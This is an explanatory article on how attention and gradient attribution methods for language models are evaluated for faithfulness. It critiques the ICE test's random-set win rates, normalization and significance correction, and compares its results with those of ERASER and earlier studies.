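A fair comparison also has to keep the same amount of text for each method. In some newer tests, each token's importance score is the probability that researchers keep it. Huang and Chan show that this favours attribution methods that give high scores to everything. If one method's scores average 0.6 and another's average 0.3, researchers will keep about 60 tokens of a 100-token text for the first and about 30 for the second. The first may then look more sufficient only because the model receives more of the text. Huang and Chan's own test therefore fixes the expected number of kept tokens in advance by raising all of a method's scores to a suitable power. Squaring 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, for example, gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which lowers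 the average from 0.6 to 0.42 without changing the ranking.

### Random baselines before ICE

ERASER has a random baseline, although Basu and Chakraborty describe it as having none. For every dataset, it reports results for randomly ranked tokens in the same table as those for attention and gradients. Image researchers were using random baselines before ERASER. Samek and colleagues plotted their AOPC scores relative to a random ordering and found that gradient heatmaps did worse than random on one collection of images, SUN397. With the same classifier and a different collection, gradients did better than random, at least for the first regions removed.

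ERASER reports one average for the rationales and one for the random rankings, but it has no test on each input. A few texts can dominate an average. Suppose there are ten texts. In one, removing the rationale lowers the score by 0.80, and removing random words lowers it by 0.10. In each of the other nine, removing the rationale lowers it by 0.02, and removing random words lowers it by 0.05. The averages are 0.098 for the rationale and 0.055 for random words, so the rationale seems nearly twice as good, even though it does worse on nine of the texts.

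Serrano and Smith had already made a comparison of this kind. In the main version of their experiment, they removed the sentence with the highest attention weight from each text, separately removed a random sentence, and checked which removal changed the model's decision. Across four datasets, in about 8 to 12 percent of texts, removing the highest-weight sentence changed the decision and removing the random one did not. The reverse was much rarer. In 84 to 90 percent of texts, neither removal changed the decision, so most comparisons were ties.

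They also compared the size of the change in the model's output probabilities, which can detect differences that don't flip the decision. The top sentence nearly always had the larger effect, but many of the differences were close to zero, even when one sentence had far more attention than the other. A single random item per text is enough for an average over thousands of texts, but gives little information about any one text. A rationale that beats one random set could be better than nearly all random sets or only slightly better than half.

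### The ICE algorithm

Basu and Chakraborty instead draw 50 random sets for every text. The procedure for one model, one dataset and one attribution method is as follows.

1. Score every token in the text with the attribution method and take the top 20 percent as the rationale.
2. Run the model on the full text, on the rationale alone, and on an empty prompt, which is the template with no text in it.
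3. Convert the score for the rationale into its normalized score retention.
4. Draw 50 random sets with as many tokens as the rationale, and calculate the retention of each in the same way.
5. Count the random sets whose retention is strictly lower than the rationale's, and divide by 50.
6. Repeat this for 500 texts and average the results.

Normalized score retention is the share of the text's effect on the score that remains when only the selected tokens are present:

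NSR(R) = [s(R) − s(∅)] / [s(x) − s(∅)]

Here s(∅) is the score on the empty prompt. Retention is 0 when a set gives the same score as the empty prompt and 1 when it gives the same score as the full text. It can also fall outside this range. For instance, it is above 1 if the model is more confident with only the rationale than with the full text.

In ICE's film-review example, the score is 0.78 for the full review, 0.72 for "gorgeous seductive" and 0.50 for the empty prompt. The retention is

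(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79

so the two adjectives preserve 79 percent of the review's effect. They beat 46 of the 50 random sets, which gives a win rate of 46/50, or 92 percent, for this text.

These numbers are best treated as an illustration. The figures for the same review with retrieval infill, which fills the gaps with tokens from other texts, differ between versions of the paper. The 46 wins are also slightly more than even a perfect rationale would get on average with such a short text. Five words form only ten pairs, so if each draw is independent and can include any pair, about five of the 50 draws will pick "gorgeous" and "seductive" themselves and tie, which leaves about 45 wins.

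Only strict wins count, so the win rate drops when a random draw picks the same tokens as the rationale, which happens often in very short texts. If the film review's rationale were a single token, one random draw in five would pick that token. The best possible rationale would then average 80 percent, and a randomly chosen one would average 40 percent instead of 50. Exact repeats quickly become rare as texts get longer, since even 16 tokens have 560 possible sets of three. Different sets can still tie if the model gives them the same score, which is more likely when its probability is close to 0 or 1.

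With 50 random sets, the win rate for one text can only move in steps of 2 percentage points. If a rationale beats half of all possible sets, sampling error will typically shift its measured win rate by about 7 points in either direction. Averaging over 500 texts reduces this error to about 0.3 points. Differences between texts add further uncertainty, which drawing more random sets can't remove.

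Each text needs 52 runs of the model: one for the full text, one for the rationale and 50 for the random sets. For 500 texts this comes to 26,000 runs, plus one for the empty prompt. The test takes about the same computing time however much the attribution method itself needed.

The win rate also ignores the margin of each win. A rationale that beats every random set by 0.001 gets 100 percent, as does one that beats them all by 0.3. This prevents the kind of text that dominated the ten-text example from dominating the average, but it also means that a rationale with a tiny effect can have a high win rate. A rationale could also have a high win rate and poor retention if the random sets do worse. If the review's rationale had scored only 0.56, its retention would be 0.06 / 0.28, or 21 percent, but it would still beat every random set that scored 0.55 or less.

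### ICE's "deletion" keeps the rationale

In ICE, Basu and Chakraborty use "deletion" to mean deleting everything except the rationale, whereas a classic deletion curve removes the important tokens. For a 233-word review, they keep about 47 words and delete the other 186. At the same point, a classic deletion curve would delete those 47 words and keep the rest. The published deletion win rates therefore test sufficiency. A win means that the model's score held up better with only the rationale than with only a random set of words.

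The difference matters when words can replace one another. Suppose a long review contains thirty admiring adjectives, and any three are enough to make the model confident. A rationale with ten of them will preserve the score almost perfectly and beat every random set with fewer than three. Removing that rationale leaves twenty adjectives, so the score hardly moves. The rationale would get a high win rate in ICE's test but could be indistinguishable from random words in a classic deletion test.

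Words that matter only in combination have the opposite effect. In the phrase "very little positive", removing "little" leaves "very positive" and might well reverse the prediction. But "little" alone is hardly evidence that a review is negative. A rationale of just that word would do well when researchers remove it and badly under ICE's test, which keeps only the rationale.

So a win rate of 92 percent doesn't mean that, 92 percent of the time, removing the rationale lowers the score more than removing a random set does. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same algorithm but remove each set of words instead of keeping it. Keeping only 20 percent of the words also changes the text much more than removing 20 percent, and the model has probably seen few such fragments in training.

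### What normalization does to the win rate

The formula for retention seems to add an important adjustment, but it mostly has no effect on who wins. For any one text, s(x) and s(∅) are fixed, and only the score of the selected set varies. Take the rationale R and a random set Q, and subtract their retentions:

NSR(R) − NSR(Q) = [s(R) − s(Q)] / [s(x) − s(∅)]

The empty prompt's score cancels out of the numerator. If the full text scores higher than the empty prompt, the denominator is positive, so R has the higher retention exactly when it has the higher raw score. Researchers would then get the same wins without normalizing. Normalization does matter for average retention, because it puts texts with different starting scores on a common scale.

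If the full text scores lower than the empty prompt, the denominator is negative and the order reverses. The set with the lower score now wins. (If the two are equal, the retention is undefined.) Take the film review again, with a score of 0.72 for the rationale and 0.60 for some random set:

| Score on the empty prompt | Retention of the rationale | Retention of the random set | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
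| 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.36 | rationale |
| 0.90 | 1.50 | 2.50 | random set |

The two rows use the same review, rationale and random set. They differ only in that the second row's model is heavily biased towards "positive" before it receives any text. The random set wins in that row, even though its score of 0.60 is further from the full text's 0.78 than the rationale's 0.72 is.

The reversal conflicts with the usual purpose of a rationale, which is to explain why the model gave its answer. If reading the text makes the model less sure of "positive", an attribution method that correctly selects the words in favour of "positive" would lose because it did so. One could argue that a set that lowers the score has reproduced the text's overall effect, but that doesn't explain why a set should win by lowering the score far more than the full text does.

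With two labels whose probabilities add up to one, the reversal can occur only when the model's answer is the label it already favours on the empty prompt. If the model favours "positive" on the empty prompt but labels a review negative, the score for "negative" has risen from below 0.5 to above it, so the denominator is positive. The reversal also cannot occur when the model has no preference on the empty prompt, because its answer to any text scores at least 0.5.

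Reversed texts can change the average win rate a lot. Suppose a rationale beats 80 percent of random sets by raw score on every text, with no ties. On the reversed texts, it beats only 20 percent. If a quarter of the texts are reversed, the reported win rate is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65 percent. If half are reversed, it is 50 percent, the same as for a rationale chosen at random. Reversals would also move a rationale that is worse than random by raw score up towards 50 percent.

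Reversals are most likely for a model that strongly favours one label and whose output depends little on the text, because its score then falls slightly above or below the empty-prompt score, depending on the text. GPT-2, the smallest of the seven models in ICE, may be such a model. With the standard prompt it labelled only 52 percent of SST-2 reviews correctly, about what it would get by giving the same answer every time. Accuracy alone can't show that GPT-2 favours one label, since a model can also be wrong half the time without favouring either.

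Huang and Chan normalize sufficiency in a similar way, but their version can't reverse the order of the sets. They measure how far the model's whole distribution over next tokens moves when they alter the text, and divide by how far it moves when they blank out the text entirely. Both quantities are distances, so neither can be negative, and a set always scores better when it keeps the output closer to the original. For ICE's win rates, a simpler remedy would be to compare the raw scores directly. This would leave the result unchanged wherever the full text scores higher than the empty prompt, and would correct the order elsewhere.

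## What does a win rate above or below 50 percent mean?

A rationale made of randomly chosen tokens would have a win rate of about 50 percent, because it is as likely to outscore another random set of the same size as to fall short of it. A rate above 50 percent means that the rationale usually preserves the prediction better than a random set does, and a rate below 50 percent means that it usually does worse.

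### Ties and the chance level

The exact chance level is slightly lower because ties count as losses. Suppose a text has C possible sets of the right size, all with different scores, and each random draw is equally likely to pick any of them. The lowest-scoring set beats none of the C sets, the next beats one, and the best beats C − 1. A rationale picked at random therefore has an expected win rate of

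[0 + 1 + … + (C − 1)] / C² = (C − 1) / (2C)

| Tokens in the text | Tokens in the rationale | Possible sets | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 40.0% |
| 10 | 2 | 45 | 48.9% |
| 15 | 3 | 455 | 49.9% |

Different sets can also tie, in texts of any length. The chance level is half the share of comparisons that don't tie, so if a fifth of all comparisons tie, the chance level is 40 percent.

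When Basu and Chakraborty removed single steps from Qwen3.5-122B's written reasoning on 343 film reviews, the model's answer never changed. If researchers scored steps only by whether removing them changed the answer, every step in this extreme case would tie and have a win rate of zero.

One remedy is to count each tie as half a win, as *Success-Odds* (2020) does when comparing two treatments. A rationale with 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses would then score 50 percent instead of 40, and the chance level would be 50 percent for texts of any length.

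### ICE's bands

Basu and Chakraborty call a win rate below 50 percent anti-faithful, 50 to 55 near-random, 55 to 60 weakly faithful and above 60 faithful. These cutoffs are conventions. For example, GPT-2's attention rationales on SST-2 scored 59.8 percent (weakly faithful) in a run on 100 reviews and 60.6 percent (faithful) in the main results, but the difference is too small to be meaningful.

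The bands also label a score of 51 near-random but a score of 49 anti-faithful. On ten-token texts, a rationale picked at random has an expected win rate of 48.9 percent, so it would usually be labeled anti-faithful rather than near-random.

### How far from 50 is far enough?

A different sample of texts would give a somewhat different win rate. Researchers can use the bootstrap to estimate how much the win rate would vary. They draw a new sample of the same size from the existing texts, allowing repeats, and recalculate the win rate. After many repetitions (200 in ICE), the 95 percent confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the recalculated win rates.

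ICE gives Llama 3.2 3B's attention rationales on e-SNLI a win rate of 86.4 percent (interval 82.1 to 90.7), which is clearly better than chance. GPT-2's gradient rationales on German text are clearly worse than chance, at 34.2 percent (interval 28.7 to 39.7).

The German interval extends 5.5 points either way. If scores near 50 have a similar margin, any score between 44.5 and 55.5 could be due to chance. Of ICE's 28 attention win rates for English under deletion, eight fall in that range. Those eight include three of the four scores below 50, which the bands would label anti-faithful.

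That range may be too cautious, because ICE's intervals are wider than 500 texts should produce. Each text's win rate lies between 0 and 100, which limits how much the texts can vary around a given average. With an average of 86.4 and 500 texts, a 95 percent interval should extend at most about 3 points either way, not 4.3. An interval as wide as the published one would need fewer than 250 texts, so either the sample was smaller or the calculation was different. (All five published intervals are also symmetric to the last decimal, which is unusual for a bootstrap and suggests a formula.)

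The range can also be based on what random rationales would score. With 500 texts and no ties, their average would fall between about 47.4 and 52.6 percent in 95 percent of experiments. Five of the 28 scores are inside this narrower range. So between five and eight of the 28 can't be distinguished from chance, depending on how many texts each score is based on.

### The test for a single text

ICE also tests each text separately. The p-value is the probability that a randomly picked rationale would do at least as well against the random sets as the actual one did. If b of the m random sets match or beat the rationale, then

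p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The rationale "gorgeous seductive" beat 46 of 50 random sets in ICE's example, so b is 4 and p is 5/51, or about 0.098. A random rationale would do this well on about one text in ten. A win rate of 92 percent on one text is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. To reach significance, the rationale would have to beat at least 49 of the 50 sets, which gives p = 2/51, or about 0.039.

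A randomly picked rationale and its 50 random sets make 51 sets in all, and the rationale is equally likely to have any rank among them. The probability that it ranks in the top five, with at most four sets beating it, is therefore 5/51, or about 0.098. Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* why dividing 4 by 50 to get 0.08 is wrong. The error is worst when the rationale beats all 50 sets, because 0/50 would mean that this could never happen by chance. A randomly picked rationale would do so on about one text in 51, or about ten texts in 500.

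Phipson and Smyth give an example from genetics. If researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each, the wrong formula gives about 30 p-values of exactly zero even when no gene has any effect. Those 30 would remain significant after any correction, since zero is below every threshold.

*More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) points out that using more random sets doesn't always make the test better at detecting a good rationale. With 39 random sets, a rationale can fail to beat one of them and still reach p = 2/40 = 0.05. With 50, it can also fail to beat only one, but it faces eleven more sets, so a good but imperfect rationale is more likely to pass with 39.

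Very short texts can hardly pass. In a five-word review, even the best pair of words has a one in ten chance of being picked at random, and more draws cannot make the evidence stronger than that. The formula is stricter because it also counts the five or so draws that repeat the best pair, which gives a p-value of about 6/51, or 0.12. Phipson and Smyth note that the formula can be very conservative when there are few distinct possibilities.

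### Correcting for 500 tests

If researchers test 500 texts and accept every p-value up to 0.098, random rationales will pass on about 49 of them. Basu and Chakraborty therefore apply a correction from Benjamini and Hochberg's *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995), which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. In ICE, this limit is 10 percent.

The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With n tests and a limit of q, the threshold for rank i is i × q/n. Researchers find the highest rank whose p-value is within its threshold and count every result up to that rank as significant, including any that missed their own thresholds.

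Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their procedure with a trial of two heart attack treatments that made 15 comparisons, including one of deaths. The p-value for deaths was 0.0095, the fourth smallest. Dividing 0.05 by 15 gives a threshold of 0.0033 for every comparison, which only the three smallest p-values met. Their procedure sets the threshold for the fourth smallest at 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.013, so the difference in deaths also counted as significant.

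In ICE, this correction combines badly with the small number of random sets. With 500 texts and a limit of 0.10, the threshold rises by only 0.0002 per rank. The smallest p-value that 50 random sets can give is 1/51, or 0.0196, and the threshold first reaches that value at rank 99. If 98 rationales beat every one of their random sets and the rest perform like random picks, none of the 98 will normally count as significant. If one more rationale has a perfect score, all 99 count. (Tied p-values take their ranks in arbitrary order, as *MMCTest* (2012) specifies, and they pass or fail together.)

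The 99 don't all need perfect scores if enough other texts come close. For example, 197 texts would also pass if the rationale beat all the random sets or all but one on each text, since the threshold at rank 197 is just above 2/51. But the number of significant texts is always either zero or at least 99, which is 19.8 percent of the total.

With 100 random sets, the smallest p-value is 1/101, and the minimum number of texts needed for any to count as significant falls to 50. This may explain a strange pattern in ICE's results for the encoder BERT. Across five datasets and four attribution methods, 17 of the 20 significance rates are exactly zero, and the other three are 11.4, 33.2 and 57.4 percent. A rate of 11.4 percent is 57 texts out of 500, which would be impossible with 50 random sets. If Basu and Chakraborty applied the correction as they describe it, they must have used at least 87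 sets for BERT, and 100 seems likely. On a dataset of 500 texts, as many as 49 rationales could then beat every random set and the rate would still be zero.

So these zeros are not evidence that BERT's rationales were no better than chance. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) points out that a large p-value does not imply that there is no effect. The significance rate can be zero even when the average win rate is well above 50 percent. Suppose the rationale beats 60 percent of all possible sets on every text. Over 500 texts, an average of 60 percent is clearly better than chance. But the probability of beating 46 or more of 50 random sets on any one text is less than one in a million, so almost certainly no text would be significant.

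Detecting a single good rationale among 500 takes far more random sets. Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024), in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*, point out that a lone small p-value has to meet the threshold for rank one. That threshold is 0.0002 here, and meeting it requires at least 4,999 random sets per text, so one configuration takes about 2.5 million model runs instead of 25,000. *Adaptive Monte Carlo Multiple Testing via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) recommends 100 times as many draws as there are tests, which would be 50,000 per text.

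Most of those draws would be wasted on obviously unremarkable rationales. Researchers can avoid this by stopping as soon as a fixed number of random sets, such as ten, have matched or beaten the rationale. A rationale that loses half its comparisons would then need only about 20 draws. Fischer and colleagues extend this idea so that researchers can also stop early when the evidence for a rationale is strong. Basu and Chakraborty mention early stopping as a way to test larger models but have not validated it.

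### What the average hides

Very different patterns can produce an average of 50 percent. The table shows three of them for 500 texts with 50 random sets each and no ties.

| Quality of the rationales | Average win rate | Texts with 46 or more wins | Texts with 4 or fewer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked at random on every text | 50% | about 49 | about 49 |
| Best possible on half the texts, worst possible on the rest | 50% | 250 | 250 |
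| Exactly middling on every text | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The win rates of random rationales spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across texts, rather than being 50 percent on each one, because every rank is equally likely. In the second row, the attribution method is excellent on half the texts and terrible on the other half. That would be useful to know, especially if the two halves differed recognizably.

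ICE's examples show that an average win rate near 50 percent can combine very different rates on individual texts. Gradient rationales for Llama 3.1 8B on SST-2 have an average win rate of 46.0 percent. Basu and Chakraborty list four reviews on which the win rate was 0 percent, including one described as a "tender, heartfelt drama", where the gradient method selected the word "a". The win rate must therefore have been above 46 percent on some other reviews.

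Higher averages are ambiguous in the same way. If a method finds the best possible rationale on one text in five and does no better than chance on the others, its average win rate is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 percent. Someone who takes this to mean that the method is faithful may trust its rationale for a particular text, but on four texts in five that rationale is no better than a random one. A histogram of the win rates for individual texts would show this.

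### Effect size

A win rate counts wins without measuring their size, so Basu and Chakraborty also report Cohen's d, which measures a difference in standard deviations. For one text, the calculation is

d = (retention of the rationale − average retention of the random sets) / standard deviation of the random sets

If the rationale has a retention of 0.79 and the random sets average 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.30, d is (0.79 − 0.43)/0.30 = 1.2. A negative d means the rationale did worse than the average random set. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

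If the retentions of the random sets follow a bell curve, these three values correspond to win rates of about 58, 69 and 79 percent on that text. ICE's cutoff for "faithful", 60 percent, corresponds to a d of only 0.25. The gradient rationales with a win rate of 46.0 percent have a d of −0.15. Basu and Chakraborty list them as anti-faithful, although the effect doesn't reach the conventional threshold for "small".

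Two configurations can have similar win rates and very different effect sizes. Attention rationales for Llama 3.1 8B on French text have a win rate of 80.8 percent and a d of 1.26, while those for Qwen 2.5 7B on Turkish text have a win rate of 79.3 percent and a d of 2.45. The Qwen rationales win about as often, but by about twice as much relative to the spread of the random sets.

However, a large d doesn't guarantee a large effect on the prediction, because d depends on that spread. If all the random sets have nearly the same retention, with a standard deviation of 0.001, a rationale that is better by 0.002 has a d of 2. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reporting the absolute difference in natural units first, then the relative difference and a confidence interval, with the p-value only as support. For a rationale, this could mean reporting that it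 preserved 79 percent of the text's effect on the score while the average random set preserved 43 percent, which is more informative than "d = 1.2" or "p = 0.098".

### Misreadings

A win rate of 80 percent doesn't mean that the rationale explains 80 percent of the prediction. Retention is closer to that idea.

The win rate also doesn't give the probability that attention beats gradients, because each method is compared with random sets, not with the other method. Suppose attention has an average win rate of 68 percent and gradients have 60 percent. Gradients could score 62 and attention 60 on eight texts out of ten, while gradients score 52 and attention 100 on the other two. Gradients would then have the better rationale on most texts despite their lower average. To find out how often one method beats the other, researchers would have to compare the two rationales directly on each text.

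A score below 50 can also mean that the chosen words strongly influenced the model in the wrong direction, so it doesn't prove that the model ignored them. In the negative review with the phrase "very little positive", keeping only "positive" would probably lower the model's score for "negative" and therefore lose to most random words.

Attribution methods can also have some ability to identify which of a model's internal features matter, but almost none to identify the direction of their effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes an experiment that steered 116 internal features and compared the effects with attribution scores. For a linear classifier, the scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects but −0.05 with their direction. A win rate combines importance and direction,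 so a low one doesn't show whether a word had no effect or counted against the answer.

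## Which scores higher, attention or gradients?

Attention rationales have a higher win rate than gradient rationales in 25 of 28 comparisons in ICE's deletion tests on English text, which cover seven language models and four datasets. Gradients did better in some older experiments on smaller networks, and in a recent independent test the better method depends on the dataset.

### Win rates in ICE

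The table gives the win rates that Basu and Chakraborty report, in percent, with attention first and gradients second. Each test kept the top 20 percent of tokens and deleted the rest.

| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 60.6 / 56.0 | 44.0 / 42.6 | 64.0 / 29.5 | 70.8 / 48.7 |
| LFM2 | 2.6 billion | 45.4 / 41.8 | 50.3 / 54.0 | 66.6 / 45.3 | 57.0 / 49.6 |
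| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 53.2 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 86.4 / 83.7 | 56.0 / 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 53.2 / 46.0 | 52.5 / 47.4 | 85.2 / 97.2 | 47.5 / 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 68.4 / 55.4 | 94.9 / 91.4 | 77.3 / 53.9 | 62.2 / 55.1 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 57.5 / 47.4 | 83.8 / 78.4 | 71.1 / 50.7 | 51.7 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek | 7 billion | 62.2 / 40.5 | 84.6 / 70.2 | 63.7 / 55.2 | 49.4 / 39.1 |
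| Average | | 57.2 / 47.1 | 68.8 / 64.7 | 73.5 / 59.4 | 56.4 / 48.5 |

Attention scores higher, averaging 64.0 percent over all 28 pairs, compared with 54.9 percent for gradients. Its average is higher on every dataset, by 14.1 points on e-SNLI, 10.1 on SST-2, 7.9 on AG News and 4.1 on IMDB. Attention falls below 50 percent in four configurations, and gradients in 14. Gradients average slightly below 50 percent on SST-2 and AG News.

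Some of the leads are too small to mean much. Basu and Chakraborty publish only a few confidence intervals, which extend 1.8 to 5.5 points either way. If two scores each have a margin of 5 points and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a margin of about 7. Attention leads by at least 7 points in 16 of the comparisons, and gradients in two. A paired comparison on the same texts would probably be more precise, but Basu and Chakraborty don't report one.

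The 28 comparisons also share models, datasets and code, so they are much weaker evidence than 28 separate experiments. For example, a quirk in how the researchers computed gradients would affect all of them. Attention still has the higher average for each of the seven models, though its lead for Llama 3.1 is only 1.4 points.

The choice of model often affects the score more than the choice of method. On IMDB, attention ranges from 44.0 to 94.9 percent across models and gradients from 42.6 to 91.4 percent, and models that score high with one method generally score high with the other. GPT-2, LFM2 and Llama 3.1, which are base models trained only to continue text, score between 42.6 and 54.0 percent across the two methods. The other four models were also trained to follow instructions, and they score between 68.6 and 94.9 percent.

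Basu and Chakraborty suggest that instruction training makes rationales for sentiment more faithful. That may be right, but they did not test any model both with and without that training, and a base model may fail to do the task. In a separate experiment with the standard prompt, GPT-2 labelled only 42 percent of IMDB reviews correctly.

GPT-2 also has the largest gap in the table, 34.5 points on e-SNLI. With the standard prompt, it got 31 percent of those examples right, about the same as guessing among three labels. The comparison is still legitimate, because a rationale can be faithful to a wrong answer, but it isn't much evidence about models that can do the task. Without GPT-2, attention's average lead on e-SNLI falls from 14.1 points to 10.7.

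### Where gradients lead

Gradients have a higher win rate than attention for LFM2 on IMDB, Mistral on AG News and Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI. They lead by 9.0 points for Mistral but only 3.7 points for LFM2, where both scores are close to chance.

Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI is the most striking exception. Its gradient rationales beat 97.2 percent of random sets, the highest win rate in the table, while its attention rationales beat 85.2 percent. The interval for the gradient score runs from 95.4 to 99.0. Basu and Chakraborty give no interval for the attention score, but even a margin of 5 points would only bring it up to 90.2, still below the gradient interval.

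Both Llama models have gradient win rates above 80 percent on e-SNLI, but the other five models range from 29.5 to 55.2 percent and average 46.9, so gradients don't do well on this dataset in general. The overall average of 59.4 percent is higher than the win rate of any of those five and lower than that of either Llama model. Instruction training can't explain the high Llama win rates, because only Llama 3.2 is instruction-trained. Attention win rates vary much less across models on this dataset, from 63.7 to 86.4 percent.

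Basu and Chakraborty write that topic classification favours gradients, and they recommend them for it. But in their deletion results on AG News, the topic dataset, attention leads for six of the seven models, by between 5.3 and 22.1 points, and gradients lead only for Mistral. They also say that either method works on long text, which fits most of the IMDB results but not DeepSeek's, where attention leads by 14.4 points.

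### BERT

For the encoder BERT, Basu and Chakraborty report sufficiency scores instead of win rates. Higher scores seem to be better here, unlike in ERASER, because the methods that score higher on IMDB also beat random sets significantly more often. The table also includes the area under the sufficiency curve, which presumably combines several rationale lengths. MultiRC is a reading-comprehension dataset.

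| Dataset | Attention, sufficiency | Gradient, sufficiency | Attention, area | Gradient, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.398 | 0.394 | 0.250 | 0.253 |
| IMDB | 0.385 | 0.519 | 0.346 | 0.345 |
| e-SNLI | 0.352 | 0.383 | 0.152 | 0.194 |
| BoolQ | 0.066 | 0.071 | 0.055 | 0.062 |
| MultiRC | 0.103 | 0.079 | 0.098 | 0.123 |

Gradient rationales beat random sets significantly on 57.4 percent of the IMDB reviews, compared with 33.2 percent for attention rationales. For six of the larger language models, by contrast, attention scores higher on IMDB. However, the two methods differ by only 0.001 in the area column, so gradients may have an advantage at one rationale length and not at others.

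On the other four datasets, the significance rate is zero for both methods, so it can't rank them. Gradients do slightly better in the area column on all four.

### The earlier case for gradients

Serrano and Smith made the first large comparison of this kind. They trained 24 classifiers, using six network designs on each of four datasets. The classifiers predicted either the topics of questions from Yahoo Answers or the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon or Yelp. Sixteen of them had an encoder that mixed information between words before the attention layer, and the other eight had no encoder.

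Serrano and Smith then counted how many attention-layer inputs they had to remove, following each ranking, to flip a decision. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, gradient order required fewer removals than attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, gradient order required fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention order did.

These gradients are not the ones behind an ordinary gradient rationale. Serrano and Smith took the derivative with respect to each attention weight, not each word's embedding. That suits their test unusually well, because they removed items by zeroing attention weights and rescaling the rest. If item i has weight αᵢ and gradient gᵢ, removing it lowers the prediction score by approximately

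αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ) × (gᵢ − ḡ)

where ḡ is the average of all the gradients, weighted by attention.

Suppose three sentences have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and gradients of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The weighted average of the gradients is 0.23. Removing the first sentence raises the score by 1.5 × 0.13, or about 0.20, because its gradient is below the average. Removing the second lowers the score by 0.43 × 0.27, or about 0.12. Gradients correctly rank the second sentence highest, while attention ranks the first highest even though removing it makes the model more confident.

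The formula also suggests that the weight multiplied by the gradient should predict the effect better than either one alone. Serrano and Smith tried ranking by this product, which often took slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradients.

In 14 of the 24 models, removing the single item with the highest attention weight changed the decision more often than removing the one with the highest gradient. The advantage of gradients therefore came from texts that needed several removals. In the models without encoders, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

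The next year, in ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues compared both methods with random rankings on seven datasets, including Evidence Inference, which contains reports of medical trials, and CoS-E, which contains commonsense questions. Their classifiers passed BERT's output through a BiLSTM and then a single attention layer. For the two datasets with the longest texts, they replaced BERT with simpler word vectors. All the scores are averages over several cutoffs.

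| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: attention | Gradient | Random | Sufficiency: attention | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 | 0.046 | −0.001 | −0.023 | −0.138 | −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.081 |
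| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.072 | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.487 |

Gradients score higher than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets. Attention does hardly better than random, except on film reviews and, to a lesser extent, e-SNLI.

Attention has better (lower) sufficiency scores than gradients on five of the seven datasets, but never by more than 0.015. Gradients lead by more than 0.11 on each of the other two, so they have the better average, 0.129 to attention's 0.153. Some of attention's five leads look even less impressive because a random ranking did better than both methods on BoolQ and as well as attention on FEVER.

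ERASER's results on e-SNLI conflict with ICE's. In ERASER, keeping the tokens with the most attention preserved the prediction worse than keeping random tokens did, and gradients did slightly better than random. In ICE, attention clearly beat random sets for all seven models and beat gradients for six of them.

Gradients don't always beat attention on BERT-type models either. In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) compared attention from the model's last layer with Input×Gradient. They removed tokens in order of importance, starting with the most important, and recorded the average share removed before the model changed its answer. A lower share is better.

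| Dataset | Attention | Input×Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (short film reviews) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| AG News | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| MultiRC | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| SemEval (sentiment) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Attention leads on four datasets and ties on MultiRC. On SST, Input×Gradient is barely better than random. The contrast with ERASER is largest on Evidence Inference, where DeYoung and colleagues found attention no better than random. Chrysostomou and Aletras used a version of BERT trained on scientific text. It classified the trials with an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.43 for ERASER's simpler network.

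### Recent language models

Huang and Chan tested instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, so their results are the closest independent comparison with ICE. They ran their deletion test, which measures how likely the model's answer is to flip, and a matching insertion test. In the deletion test, higher values are better:

| Model and dataset | Attention | Input×Gradient | Saliency | Random |
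|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, IMDB | 0.257 | 0.193 | 0.168 | 0.177 |
| Llama, SST-2 | 0.331 | 0.306 | 0.274 | 0.287 |
| Llama, BoolQ | 0.239 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.229 |
| Mistral, IMDB | 0.272 | 0.195 | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 0.355 | 0.284 | 0.283 | 0.290 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.306 | 0.234 |

In the insertion test, lower values are better, because the model should return to its original answer early:

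| Model and dataset | Attention | Input×Gradient | Saliency | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
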